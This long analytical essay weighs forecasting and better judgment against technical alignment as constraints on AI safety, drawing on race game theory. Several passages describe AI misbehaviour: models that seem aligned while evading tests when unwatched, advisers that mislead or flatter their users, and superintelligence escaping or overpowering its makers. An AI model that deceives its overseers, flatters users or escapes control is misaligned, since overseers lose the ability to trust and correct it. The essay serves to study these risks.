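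Newport thinks probabilities are useful mainly because they expose disagreement. Two officials who both call a risk "likely" may discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, and can then find out why. When a grant investigator at the charity Founders Pledge looked into a grant for forecasting at a security think tank, almost everyone they spoke to regarded good forecasts as a by-product of asking clear questions and bringing disagreements into the open. If they are right, looking for decisions that followed a forecast will miss much of the benefit. But that benefit is harder to prove, because nobody knows how the same discussion would have gone without the numbers.

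Siegel's experience is harder for the advocates to explain. His companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. He says that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the forecasts, never because the software was poor or the predictions weren't accurate enough. He concludes that organisations are not built to change course in response to a forecast.

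Siegel has a motive to blame his customers instead of his product, and customers who leave may give him polite excuses. But he gains little by telling future clients that past ones wasted their forecasts. His customers had also chosen to pay for forecasting, so they were probably more receptive than most organisations. Governments have abandoned forecasting systems too, including an internal prediction market in Britain and one that American intelligence agencies ran.

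Josh Rosenberg runs the Forecasting Research Institute, which by Abramovitch's count has received tens of millions of dollars. In his reply, Rosenberg concedes that forecasting research has had far less impact than he had long hoped. But he says it has informed some very important decisions, and that serious efforts to make it useful to decision-makers began only in the last few years.

His clearest public example concerns benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. In a tournament the institute ran on threats to humanity's survival, forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that progress on these tests had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving later offered funding for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its announcement. People told the institute that the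 tournament had contributed to the decision.

Rosenberg's other examples are more impressive but harder to assess. He says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards that more capable models require, advised senior American national security officials, and informed research at American and British government agencies. He could not make public most of the details outsiders would need to judge what the institute changed. He has shown case studies to the institute's funders instead.

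Rosenberg also argues that much of the benefit is diffuse. The International AI Safety Report, *The New York Times* and *The Economist* all cite the institute's research, and each may slightly change many readers' views of AI. He would therefore compare the institute with a think tank, or with Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, because such organisations rarely learn what readers do with their work. This claim about conceptual use is reasonable, but a citation shows only that someone noticed the research, and a presentation to an agency shows little more. Abramovitch replied that diffuse benefits are difficult but not impossible to measure. He suggested estimating how much a better decision was worth and how much the institute had increased the chance of it.

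The benchmark programme is better evidence because it was an actual decision. But the organisation that made it already believed in forecasting and had commissioned research from the institute, so it was about as receptive as an institution can be. The confidential cases could be much stronger evidence. The most serious decisions are often secret, so the shortage of public successes is weaker evidence against forecasting than Abramovitch suggests. Still, outsiders have little reason to believe that the successes are large.

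Influence can also do harm if the advice is poor. In the same tournament, highly accurate forecasters known as superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. One critic considers even 1% ludicrously low and fears that the institute's advice may have made AI companies' policies worse. Rosenberg himself finds that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Institutions may have been better off ignoring some of these forecasts.

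Other forecasters never expected to change particular decisions. In the LessWrong discussion of Abramovitch's essay, a forecaster who runs yearly surveys of predictions about AI agreed that the record so far isn't great. The surveys are meant to show whether AI is advancing faster than people expected, and whose predictions deserve attention. Another participant recalled that many news outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning the 2016 election, and credited prediction markets with the more sensible odds that journalists publish now. That would be an improvement in public understanding, though the outlets may have learned from their own failure in 2016 rather than from prediction markets.

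A controlled trial could settle more than these anecdotes can. Researchers have run field experiments on how officials respond to other kinds of evidence. But the economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies, knew of no randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, and she is planning one. She already uses forecasts to help choose the size of her own experiments, which is a modest but definite example of instrumental use.

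### How a benefit shrinks on its way to action

Sceptics can accept most of what the advocates say and still expect better advice to achieve little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the risk from AI comes from decision-makers' false beliefs. Suppose also that sound advice reaches 60% of these people, that half of those it reaches believe it, and that 40% of those who believe it are free to act. The share of the risk that the advice removes is then:

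0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is divided into 100 equal parts, and 50 of them come from false beliefs. Advice reaches the people responsible for 30 of those parts and convinces the people responsible for 15, but only the people responsible for 6 can act on it. If the chance of catastrophe was 20%, it falls to 18.8%. Someone who considered only how much of the risk comes from false beliefs might have expected it to fall to 10%. Finnveden's guess that accurate beliefs would more than halve the risk of an AI takeover resembles the first number, the share of risk that comes from false beliefs. It doesn't estimate how much of that risk lies with people whom advice would reach, who would be convinced by it, or who could act on it.

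The calculation assumes that each person controls a separate part of the risk, and the result changes greatly if they don't. Each decision-maker has a 12% chance (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4) of hearing the advice, believing it and being free to act. Suppose there are five such people and their chances are independent. If any one of them could prevent the disaster alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%, and the advice removes nearly a quarter of the risk. If all five must act, the chance is about 1 in 40,000, and the advice removes almost none of the risk.

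Sceptics will say that AI development is like the second case, because one reckless company could cause a catastrophe. Advocates can answer that leaders influence one another, so their chances aren't independent. It would also help if one government could restrain all five.

### Can the fractions rise?

The advocates' best answer is that all of these fractions can be raised. They multiply, so raising several at once has a large effect. If advice reached 90% of decision-makers instead of 60%, 75% of those believed it, and 60% of the believers were free to act, it would remove about 20% of the risk instead of 6%.

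AI may help most by getting forecasts to decision-makers. Rosenberg expects it to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. An official could then ask the question that matters to a decision and supply confidential documents as background. He has heard that using such documents is especially important to decision-makers. He also finds that forecasts of a particular policy's effects often help them most, and prediction markets are bad at providing these. Coefficient Giving wanted AI tools that would turn a vague worry into questions with measurable answers. These tools would address the complaint that forecasters answer the wrong questions, and they might let a leader consult them directly rather than through officials who remove the numbers.

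Better explanations could make decision-makers more likely to believe forecasts. Coefficient Giving warned that a record of accuracy often isn't enough to convince them, and wanted AI to explain the reasoning behind each forecast in a way that suits the reader. Siegel's product now presents forecasts as part of a small set of plausible futures, because senior people think in those terms and tend to ignore a bare figure of 63%.

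Investors seem to agree that presentation matters. Mohamed Elrashid, who won first place in Manifund's competition, compares Mantic, which sells short reports containing probabilities, with Simile, which sells simulations of how organisations and their customers might behave. Mantic raised $4 million in its first funding round, while Simile raised $100 million in February 2026. But one of Simile's customers uses it to decide where to put products on shop shelves, which threatens nobody's position. Feldman and March would also point out that organisations can buy advice without using it.

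Freedom to act is the hardest fraction to raise. If the advice reached everyone and everyone believed it, but only 40% were free to act, it would remove only 20% of the risk (0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.4). Greater accuracy and clearer writing can't raise that limit. Coordination tools might, if they let rivals slow down together. Siegel suggests that leaders could agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. For example, a company might promise to delay a model if forecasters put the chance of a serious accident above 5%. Finnveden argued that people accept such a rule more easily before they know its results. However, managers with the power to make the rule can usually break it.

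The fractions also affect one another. Siegel's managers seem to have dismissed forecasts partly because they were not free to act on them, so people with more freedom may be more willing to believe. Belief can in turn give people more freedom to act, since a company that fears losing its investors' support can slow down more easily once the investors share its worries. Either effect would make the advocates' plan work better than multiplying the fractions suggests. But the people easiest to reach and convince may already be careful, and correcting their errors would remove less of the risk. Rosenberg finds leaders in AI unusually open to forecasts, which is encouraging if they include the people most likely to make a disastrous decision.

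Even the 6% reduction in the example could be worth paying for. If $100 million lowered the chance of a global catastrophe from 20% to 18.8%, few other purchases would do as much good. The calculation also leaves out any good that analysis does without persuading leaders. But judgment is the bottleneck only if improving it would achieve more than other uses of the same effort. Sceptics think the effort would achieve more if it went into changing what leaders are free to do, through laws, incentives and agreements that rivals can verify.

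## The rejoinder that technical alignment is the binding constraint

A third group of critics thinks the AI transition could end in disaster even if every leader heard good advice, believed it and was free to act on it, because nobody would know how to build a very capable AI system safely. Some critics add that AI advice can't be the remedy, because people have no good reason to trust an AI system's advice until they know what the system is aiming at. On this view, AI can supply wisdom only after someone has solved much of the alignment problem. A person can accept either argument without the other.

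### Wise leaders without a method

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, make the starkest case that wisdom would not be enough. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every kind of thinking, would kill everyone even if its builders were wise.

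Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give a shorter version in *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares helped write. They argue that AI will not stop improving when it matches people. In the board game Go, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest in about a year. They expect a superintelligent system to pursue goals, and they think present methods would very probably give it the wrong ones. Because the system would also surpass people in economic, scientific and military ability, they conclude that the expected result of building it with anything like today's methods is human extinction.

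If they are right, good judgment makes no difference once a company starts building AI. A conscientious surgeon in 1820 still lost patients to infection, because nobody knew what caused it. A careful AI company could likewise take longer and test more than its rivals but still use the same inadequate methods.

People who work on the problem disagree about how bad the methods are. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and considers its case unproven. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Claude's developer, Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says he would probably trust the considered values of one Claude model over those of a typical person. But he is still very worried about future models.

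Yudkowsky and Soares propose a political remedy, an international ban on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the book's online supplement, they leave open whether world leaders will come to believe in the danger, but they think stopping the race is realistic if leaders do. Since some governments might remain unconvinced and reckless, they think the ban would need monitoring and strict enforcement, for which the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons offer some precedent. Leaders would need judgment to recognise a danger they had never seen and to decide what to do about a country that refused to stop.

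Their view doesn't clearly make alignment research the bottleneck either. Kraus recounts that in 2022, in an ostensible April Fools' joke, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". Someone who believes that should expect another million dollars to do more good if spent on convincing governments than on alignment research. On that point, Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the advocates of better judgment than they first appear. But they might see little need for leaders to have elaborate AI advisers or forecasting tools, because they think anyone who pauses to ask will see how little people understand AI systems.

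Alignment research is therefore more plausibly the bottleneck if alignment is hard but solvable with effort, as many people who build AI think it is.

### How far developers think their methods reach

In 2026 several leading developers publicly admitted that their alignment methods may not work on more advanced systems. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic considered a future in which AI systems design their own successors. It was least certain about whether and how anyone would solve the alignment problem in that future. The models might discover solutions that people had missed, or be wise enough to halt if they found none. Or the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound over generations until people lost control. Anthropic added that people might be unable to build the tools needed to tell which of these was happening. Good judgment would then be of limited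 use to leaders, because they would have no reliable evidence to base it on.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a similar view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarises him as saying that alignment is the core problem of AI research and that nobody is prepared for what is coming.

Paul Christiano led OpenAI's alignment work before heading the Alignment Research Center, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. He spoke as a private citizen in an interview reported in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He expects that better grading of models' work and fixes for cheating on training tasks will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves.

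Several approaches together could have better odds than any one of them. If three approaches each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If they would all fail for the same reason, it would still be 40%. An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) describes one possible shared reason: models are becoming so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to test how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. The researcher expects models to seem aligned more and more often, even when they are not.

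Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. This view comes close to treating judgment as the bottleneck, because it implies that the methods are good enough, or soon will be, if people train and inspect their models carefully and hold back the ones that look wrong.

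In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He had already written in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that competence and care may be nearly all that anyone needs if Anthropic's approaches can solve the problems, but that Anthropic's carefulness won't be enough if the problems go well beyond those approaches. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does not think people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, so it wants many years of slowdown.

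Developers have commercial reasons to sound confident, so their doubts are more credible than their reassurances. Anthropic has also acted on its doubts. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. The company used judgment in place of a technical method that did not exist yet. This was only a partial substitute, because a company can keep developing models without releasing them, and Amodei still calls a pause in development infeasible and undesirable.

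### Problems that leaders can't see

A company can hold back a model only if it knows that something is wrong. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand from problems that are obscure to them or fall in a common blind spot. He assumes that leaders will probably not release a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but they may well release one with a hidden problem. For example, a company can see that a model gives criminals instructions, but nobody may notice for years that it reasons badly about ethics.

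Dai concludes that solving visible problems can do harm. Suppose leaders are holding back a powerful system because of a visible flaw that researchers expect to fix in five years. If the researchers fix it in three, the system comes out two years earlier, leaving two years less to find its hidden flaws. Making a hidden problem visible doesn't hasten release in this way. Dai considers it almost as good as solving the problem, because leaders who can see the problem will wait to release the system.

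If Dai is right, whether judgment or alignment is the bottleneck for AI safety depends on the problem. Visible problems need a technical solution, but someone must first use judgment to notice the hidden ones and explain them to the people in charge.

Readers of the essay disputed the assumption that leaders will wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that people with the wrong incentives can fail to notice even an obvious problem. The contract is only one case, and an offensive chatbot is far less serious than a system that could escape human control. Anthropic's decision to hold back its models suggests that some leaders will wait. But Dai's argument is weaker wherever leaders would go ahead anyway, because a visible problem would not delay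 them, so researchers might as well solve it.

Dai also reports an older argument from Christiano that work on visible problems can be a step towards solving hidden ones. Researchers who learn to align current models may gain the knowledge they need to align much more capable ones. Dai isn't convinced, and wonders whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer to work on.

*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists the problems Dai has tried to bring to people's attention over the years. He finds it hard not to feel somewhat hopeless about making all of them clear to the people who matter. He sees future AI advisers as a possible source of hope, since they might understand the problems even if today's leaders don't. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and he thinks few people are working on that.

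### Does good advice presuppose alignment?

The other argument is that people can't trust an AI adviser whose aims they don't know. People most want AI advice on questions they can't answer themselves. They usually can't check the answers either, so they must rely on the adviser's honesty. Whether an AI system is honest depends on what its training has led it to pursue, and shaping that reliably is the alignment problem. So people can count on good AI advice only after they have solved alignment, the problem the advice was meant to help with.

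Yudkowsky made a similar objection in TIME in 2023, when he attacked OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do "our AI alignment homework". The objection is strongest when the AI is asked about AI itself. For example, a company might ask its best model whether that model can safely design the next one. A model with bad aims would have a reason to say yes. If models increasingly seem aligned when they are not, years of honest answers on other subjects, such as tax law, would not show that this answer was honest.

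But this argument applies to automated alignment research as well as to tools for judgment, and Christiano's account suggests that such research is the best hope for aligning superintelligence. Someone who rejects AI advice on strategy because nobody can verify the adviser's aims should worry at least as much about a safety method designed by the same system. A critic can consistently reject both, as Yudkowsky does. It is harder to accept the research while rejecting the advice on these grounds, unless people can check the research more easily.

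### How much alignment an adviser needs

The argument is weaker if alignment is a matter of degree. An autonomous agent carries out long tasks by itself, but an adviser's words can do damage only if a person acts on them, so an adviser can be less reliable than an agent and still be useful.

The difference can be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an adviser misleads people on 10% of important questions and they catch 70% of the misleading answers. They are then misled on 3% of the questions, which may well be better than they would do alone. Suppose instead that an agent takes 1,000 actions that nobody reviews, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. That rate is a hundredth of the adviser's 10%, yet the chance that the agent causes serious harm at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

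This advantage depends on people checking the advice. If a government approves every recommendation without reading it, the adviser is effectively an agent. If the question is whether to build superintelligence, and nobody can spot a misleading answer, the full 10% applies to a decision that people can't reverse. A more capable adviser may also be more persuasive, so people may catch fewer of its deceptions just as they start to ask it harder questions.

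People can use some advice without trusting the adviser. A proof that a computer can check is equally good whoever wrote it. If an adviser points out a forgotten clause in a treaty, anyone can look it up, so the advice helps even if the adviser's motives are bad. Most strategic advice can't be fully checked in this way, but parts of it can. An adviser can supply facts, objections and options for people to examine, and leave the final judgment to them.

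People can also compare AI advisers. Three independent systems that each mislead on 10% of questions would all mislead on the same question only 0.1% of the time. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests that groups with different politics could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the systems converge. This works well against a bias that one owner has added, but badly against a flaw that every system picks up from the same training methods, which is the kind that worries alignment researchers.

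Leaders can make allowances for human advisers whose aims are uncertain because they have a lifetime's experience of what people want, but they lack that experience with AI models. A single flawed model could also mislead every government in the same direction, whereas no human adviser counsels them all at once.

The argument also applies less to the systems people have now. If Hubinger is right that current models are pretty well aligned, people can use them as advisers today and still refuse to trust later ones. In the discussion under *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, one reply suggests that the models of 2025 may already be good enough for any tool that everyone needs. More advanced AI might be necessary only for narrower jobs, such as international coordination or the oversight of AI companies, but these are the jobs where an adviser with bad aims could do the most damage.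 So the argument gives little reason to avoid most everyday tools, but a strong reason not to rely on unverified advice for a few very important decisions.

### Research that serves both aims

An AI adviser could also give poor advice without being hostile. Finnveden worries that developers may be unable to get an AI system to use all its knowledge for their purposes. If the system can use more of that knowledge for its own goals than they can for theirs, it could take them by surprise. Even without such goals, developers may get its full ability only on tasks that are easier to score than advice.

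Finnveden points to three related areas of research that could narrow this gap.

- Scalable oversight helps people to supervise AI on work they could not check unaided, for example by breaking an argument into small parts and examining a sample of them.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation is the study of how a strong model behaves when a weaker supervisor trains it.
- Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it already knows.

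All three could help people align AI and could also make AI advice more trustworthy. They would let people accept claims whose supporting arguments they have spot-checked, even if they doubt an AI system's bare assertions. Finnveden expects them to help most where feedback is poor, such as in forecasting and strategy. A funder can therefore support this research without deciding which constraint binds first.

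Anthropic has tested how well AI can do some of this research. In April 2026 it asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. It scored methods by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up research on supervision when success is easy to measure, but much weaker evidence that it can help with supervising advice that nobody can score.

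### Avoiding what nobody can align

Raymond Douglas, who suggested putting coordination ahead of alignment, hopes that society could decline to build what it can't align. He thinks that a society past some threshold, perhaps a high one, would reason, coordinate and steer its institutions well enough to remove most of the risk that people will destroy themselves. He expects that people can approach that threshold gradually, and that much of the progress will make further progress easier.

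Douglas recognises that coordination alone is too low a standard, because a dictatorship, or a misaligned AI in charge of everything, might also stop a society from destroying itself. The hard part is keeping the society attached to what is good. Governments would need more power to stop dangerous projects, and citizens would need more power over governments.

One of his readers also asked why the result would not be a few factions, each internally peaceful and well coordinated, that were all wrong about something important and in conflict with each other. Another doubted that any threshold could make people permanently safe, because new problems will always need new thinking. A respondent accepted this and proposed a more modest goal, a tipping point after which society can solve new problems as they appear.

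Douglas concedes that his plan may have its own alignment problem. People are still not very good at building institutions that accept correction, or at stopping groups inside them from pursuing their own aims. If these problems are as hard as aligning AI, his plan gains nothing by avoiding the technical one.

One commenter argued that institutions are already under much better control than an equally powerful AI would be. People can tell the US Federal Reserve to seek maximum employment and stable prices, and it mostly does so within legal and ethical limits, without catastrophic mistakes. The commenter thought that if someone built an AI that could replace the Federal Reserve and behaved equally well, people would say alignment had been solved. A fair comparison is therefore with a future AI with the same powers, rather than with the chatbots of 2025.

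The same commenter still thought institutions might be harder to improve than AI, because nobody can copy an institution to run tests on it, inspect its workings as researchers inspect a neural network, or adjust it by small automatic steps. Powerful institutions also exist already, so reformers have to start with them as they are. The commenter turned out to have misread Douglas, who had not meant to say which problem was harder.

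Douglas added that aligning an AI can't fully replace work on institutions. If an AI ran the Federal Reserve, someone would have to decide what it should be loyal to. Making it loyal to another institution would bring back the original problem, while making it loyal to some combination of everyone's preferences would require people to solve a different hard problem.

The Federal Reserve is a favourable example, since it has a clear mandate and a long record. It also depends on thousands of employees who could object to an outrageous order, a safeguard that would disappear if AI replaced them. The comparison makes Douglas's plan look more feasible, because people have controlled powerful institutions before but never a superintelligence. But the plan requires rival states and companies to restrain one another, which is harder than managing one central bank.

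### When each can replace the other

A cheap and dependable technical solution can make up for poor judgment. Without one, good judgment can still protect people for as long as they hold off building the dangerous system. Whether they need both therefore depends partly on how long they can wait. Suppose, for illustration, that leaders halt the development of superintelligence, that researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a reliable alignment method, and that leaders build superintelligence as soon as researchers find one or the halt ends. The chance of having a method in time is then 19% with a two-year halt and 65% with a ten-year halt. If better research raises the yearly chance to 20%, those chances rise to 36% and 89%. Faster research adds 17 percentage points in the shorter halt and 24 in the longer one, so over this range, more time makes faster research more valuable, and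 vice versa. With a thirty-year halt, the chance is already 96% at the slower rate. Faster research adds only about 4 points, so a society that could wait that long would have little need to hurry its researchers. This is why Douglas can reasonably hope to sidestep alignment with very strong coordination, while people who expect to gain only a few years need progress on both alignment and judgment.

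Pachocki's proposal for pacing AI combines restraint by companies with technical progress. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies would adopt common limits on their models and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to be a useful assistant. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that uncertainty about alignment makes it essential to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, but he warns that pretraining loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. The milestones would not restrain companies that ignored the limits, and if researchers never reached a milestone, companies would have to stop indefinitely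 or break their promise.

Technically capable projects can also fail for human reasons. In the discussion of *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, one participant compares alignment optimists to engineers who believe they could build a safe aircraft at the first attempt. The engineers might know enough, but the team would quarrel, discover mistakes too late and cut corners because a rival was ahead. The participant also points out that an AI could do exactly what people wanted and still bring disaster.

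People also have to recognise when it is safe to end a halt. If AI systems can seem aligned when they are not, leaders could consult honest experts, weigh the evidence sensibly and still end the halt too early. A better test of an AI system's goals would help them more with that decision than wiser advice on other matters.

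## Whether AI developers race from ignorance or from incentives

Good advice can slow an AI race only if the developers are making a mistake. If they race because they underestimate the danger, accurate forecasts might stop them. But they will learn little from those forecasts if they already understand the danger and race because stopping alone would ruin them.

Finnveden claims that most of the risk comes from unforced errors, which implies that developers race from ignorance. If so, developers who come to see the danger clearly will slow down, even if they lose something by it. If incentives drive the race instead, well-informed developers will keep racing while saying publicly that they are worried.

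The two explanations can also combine. Finnveden, in an essay for Forethought, observes that self-serving incentives distort what people believe. An executive whose fortune depends on releasing the next model has a reason to find the optimists persuasive. That executive really is mistaken about the danger, but more evidence may not help much, because the financial incentive that encouraged the mistake remains.

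### A game with two developers

A small game with invented numbers shows what better beliefs could change. Two developers each choose caution or racing. If both are cautious, each gets 6. If at least one races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each loses 20. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, a lone racer gets 10 and its cautious rival gets 1, while two racers get 4 each.

A lone racer therefore gets 10(1 − p) − 20p on average. If p is 0.05, that is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. The same method gives the other averages.

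| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Developer's payoff at p = 0.05 | Developer's payoff at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Caution | 6 | 6 |
| Racing | Caution | 8.5 | 4 |
| Caution | Racing | −0.05 | −3.2 |
| Racing | Racing | 2.8 | −0.8 |

If both developers put the danger at 5%, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 2.8, although each would get 6 if both were cautious.

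If better forecasts persuade both developers that the danger is 20%, neither has a reason to break a truce, because racing against a cautious rival earns 4, less than the 6 from a truce. But a developer that expects its rival to race still loses less by racing than by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who each run after a hare if they expect the others to leave. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when 10 − 30p falls below 6, which happens when p rises above about 0.133.

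Better beliefs can make mutual caution stable, but they don't create it. Two developers who both know the danger is 20% may keep racing because neither trusts the other to stop.

Better beliefs do reduce how much developers need to trust each other. At p = 0.15, caution is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is at least 84% likely to be cautious. That threshold falls to 55% at p = 0.2 and 30% at p = 0.3. An unreliable promise from a rival might therefore be enough for developers who are very afraid, but not for those who are only slightly afraid.

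The stag hunt also depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each racer has an independent 20% chance of causing the catastrophe. With two racers, the chance of catastrophe is then 36%, and racing against a racer yields −4.64, which is worse than the −3.2 from holding back. Holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did, so understanding the danger would be enough to end the race. The assumption of independent risks may be realistic if the main danger is separate accidents, since each reckless developer adds more of them. It is less realistic if the danger comes from the first superintelligence anyone builds, because a developer that drops out may only change who builds it.

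People who accept the incentive diagnosis would rather change the payoffs. If a government fined each racer 3, a lone racer at p = 0.05 would get 5.5 instead of 8.5, and two racers would get −0.2 each. Caution would then be the better choice whether or not the other developer raced, even if nobody changed their mind about the danger. A law could also account for people the game leaves out. The 20 covers only the developers' own losses, but most of the people harmed by a catastrophe would be outsiders, whom a selfish developer would ignore even if perfectly informed. But legislators have to believe in the danger before they will pass such a law, so judgment may matter more in governments than in the companies.

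### What the published models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus care builds the first AI. If the winner's care was 0.7, its AI causes a disaster with probability 0.3. The model also includes the teams' enmity towards each other, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

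The model became known for its conclusion that information can be dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas give full precautions and no risk if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to make up for it. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 42%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to about 19% and 23%.

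The teams in the model know exactly how dangerous each choice is and cut corners anyway, so the model illustrates the incentive diagnosis well. The harmful information is about how strong each team is, so the model gives no reason to hide evidence about danger. But AI for epistemics would probably supply both kinds of information, since a system that can forecast accidents can also forecast a rival's next AI system.

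*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race between countries is closer to a stag hunt. The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. The paper argues that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat its makers. If its makers did control it, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy. Rational governments would therefore prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if they expected others to.

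Katzke and Futerman also give an example of a government that races despite knowing the danger. In it, the United States thinks that if it races, it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence and a 10% chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, whatever the result. It races because 10% is the smaller risk. More evidence that superintelligence is dangerous would not change this decision unless it raised the risk of losing control above 20%. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would change it.

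Katzke and Futerman argue that such an agreement need not be perfectly reliable. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing 1, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to keep its word. This result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would make restraint the better choice. They have good reasons to set the payoff low if the assumptions about superintelligence hold, but companies mostly race to build products that they expect to be very profitable and far less powerful. A company also doesn't fear invasion if it loses. Their argument therefore applies more to governments than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

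*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for either game. In its model, two countries each choose whether to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning is worth, how sure the countries are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad they think losing control would be. The worse they think it would be, the more likely a race is to turn into a stag hunt, and then into a pause that both prefer whatever the other does. In between, the leader may be frightened enough to pause while the country behind sees its chance and races. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are almost level.

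Roussel and colleagues change how bad a catastrophe seems, while the game above changes how likely it is. Either change can stop a developer from wanting to race against a cautious rival. At p = 0.05, for example, this happens if the developer would lose more than 70 in a catastrophe instead of 20. Two people could agree on every forecast and still choose differently because one cares more about the worst outcome, so part of what looks like ignorance may be a difference in values.

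Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, government actions and opinion polls as evidence that a pause is becoming more realistic. A 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Two of the article's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. But the model is about what leaders would give up to avoid the danger, and letters and polls record what people say about it.

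### If AI advisers warned against the race

The catastrophe Goldhaber hopes AI advisers could avert is an intelligence explosion. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. A good adviser should see this coming and warn people while there is still time to avoid it. The adviser would need to be reasonably well aligned and good at analysing policy, but not superhuman, and people would have to believe it.

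The AI advisers might never give such a warning. Goldhaber fears that they could flatter their users or play down the danger to suit the companies that made them. An adviser would need a sense of duty like that of a good doctor, who serves a patient's health even when the patient would prefer to hear something else.

The warning could also reach only some of the developers. Suppose one developer in the game consults a cautious adviser and concludes that the danger is 20%, while the other consults a less cautious one and still puts it at 5%. The second developer will race whatever the first does. The first knows this, so it races too, despite the good advice. Advocates of the idea therefore want institutions that don't depend on any single model, such as structured debates and a shared body of knowledge that all the advisers use.

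If everyone does hear the same warning, it could achieve more than the change in p suggests. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to be cautious if it expects the other to be. A public recommendation from advisers both sides trust can create that expectation, even though it binds nobody. In a prisoner's dilemma it would achieve nothing, because each side would race even if it were certain that the other would be cautious.

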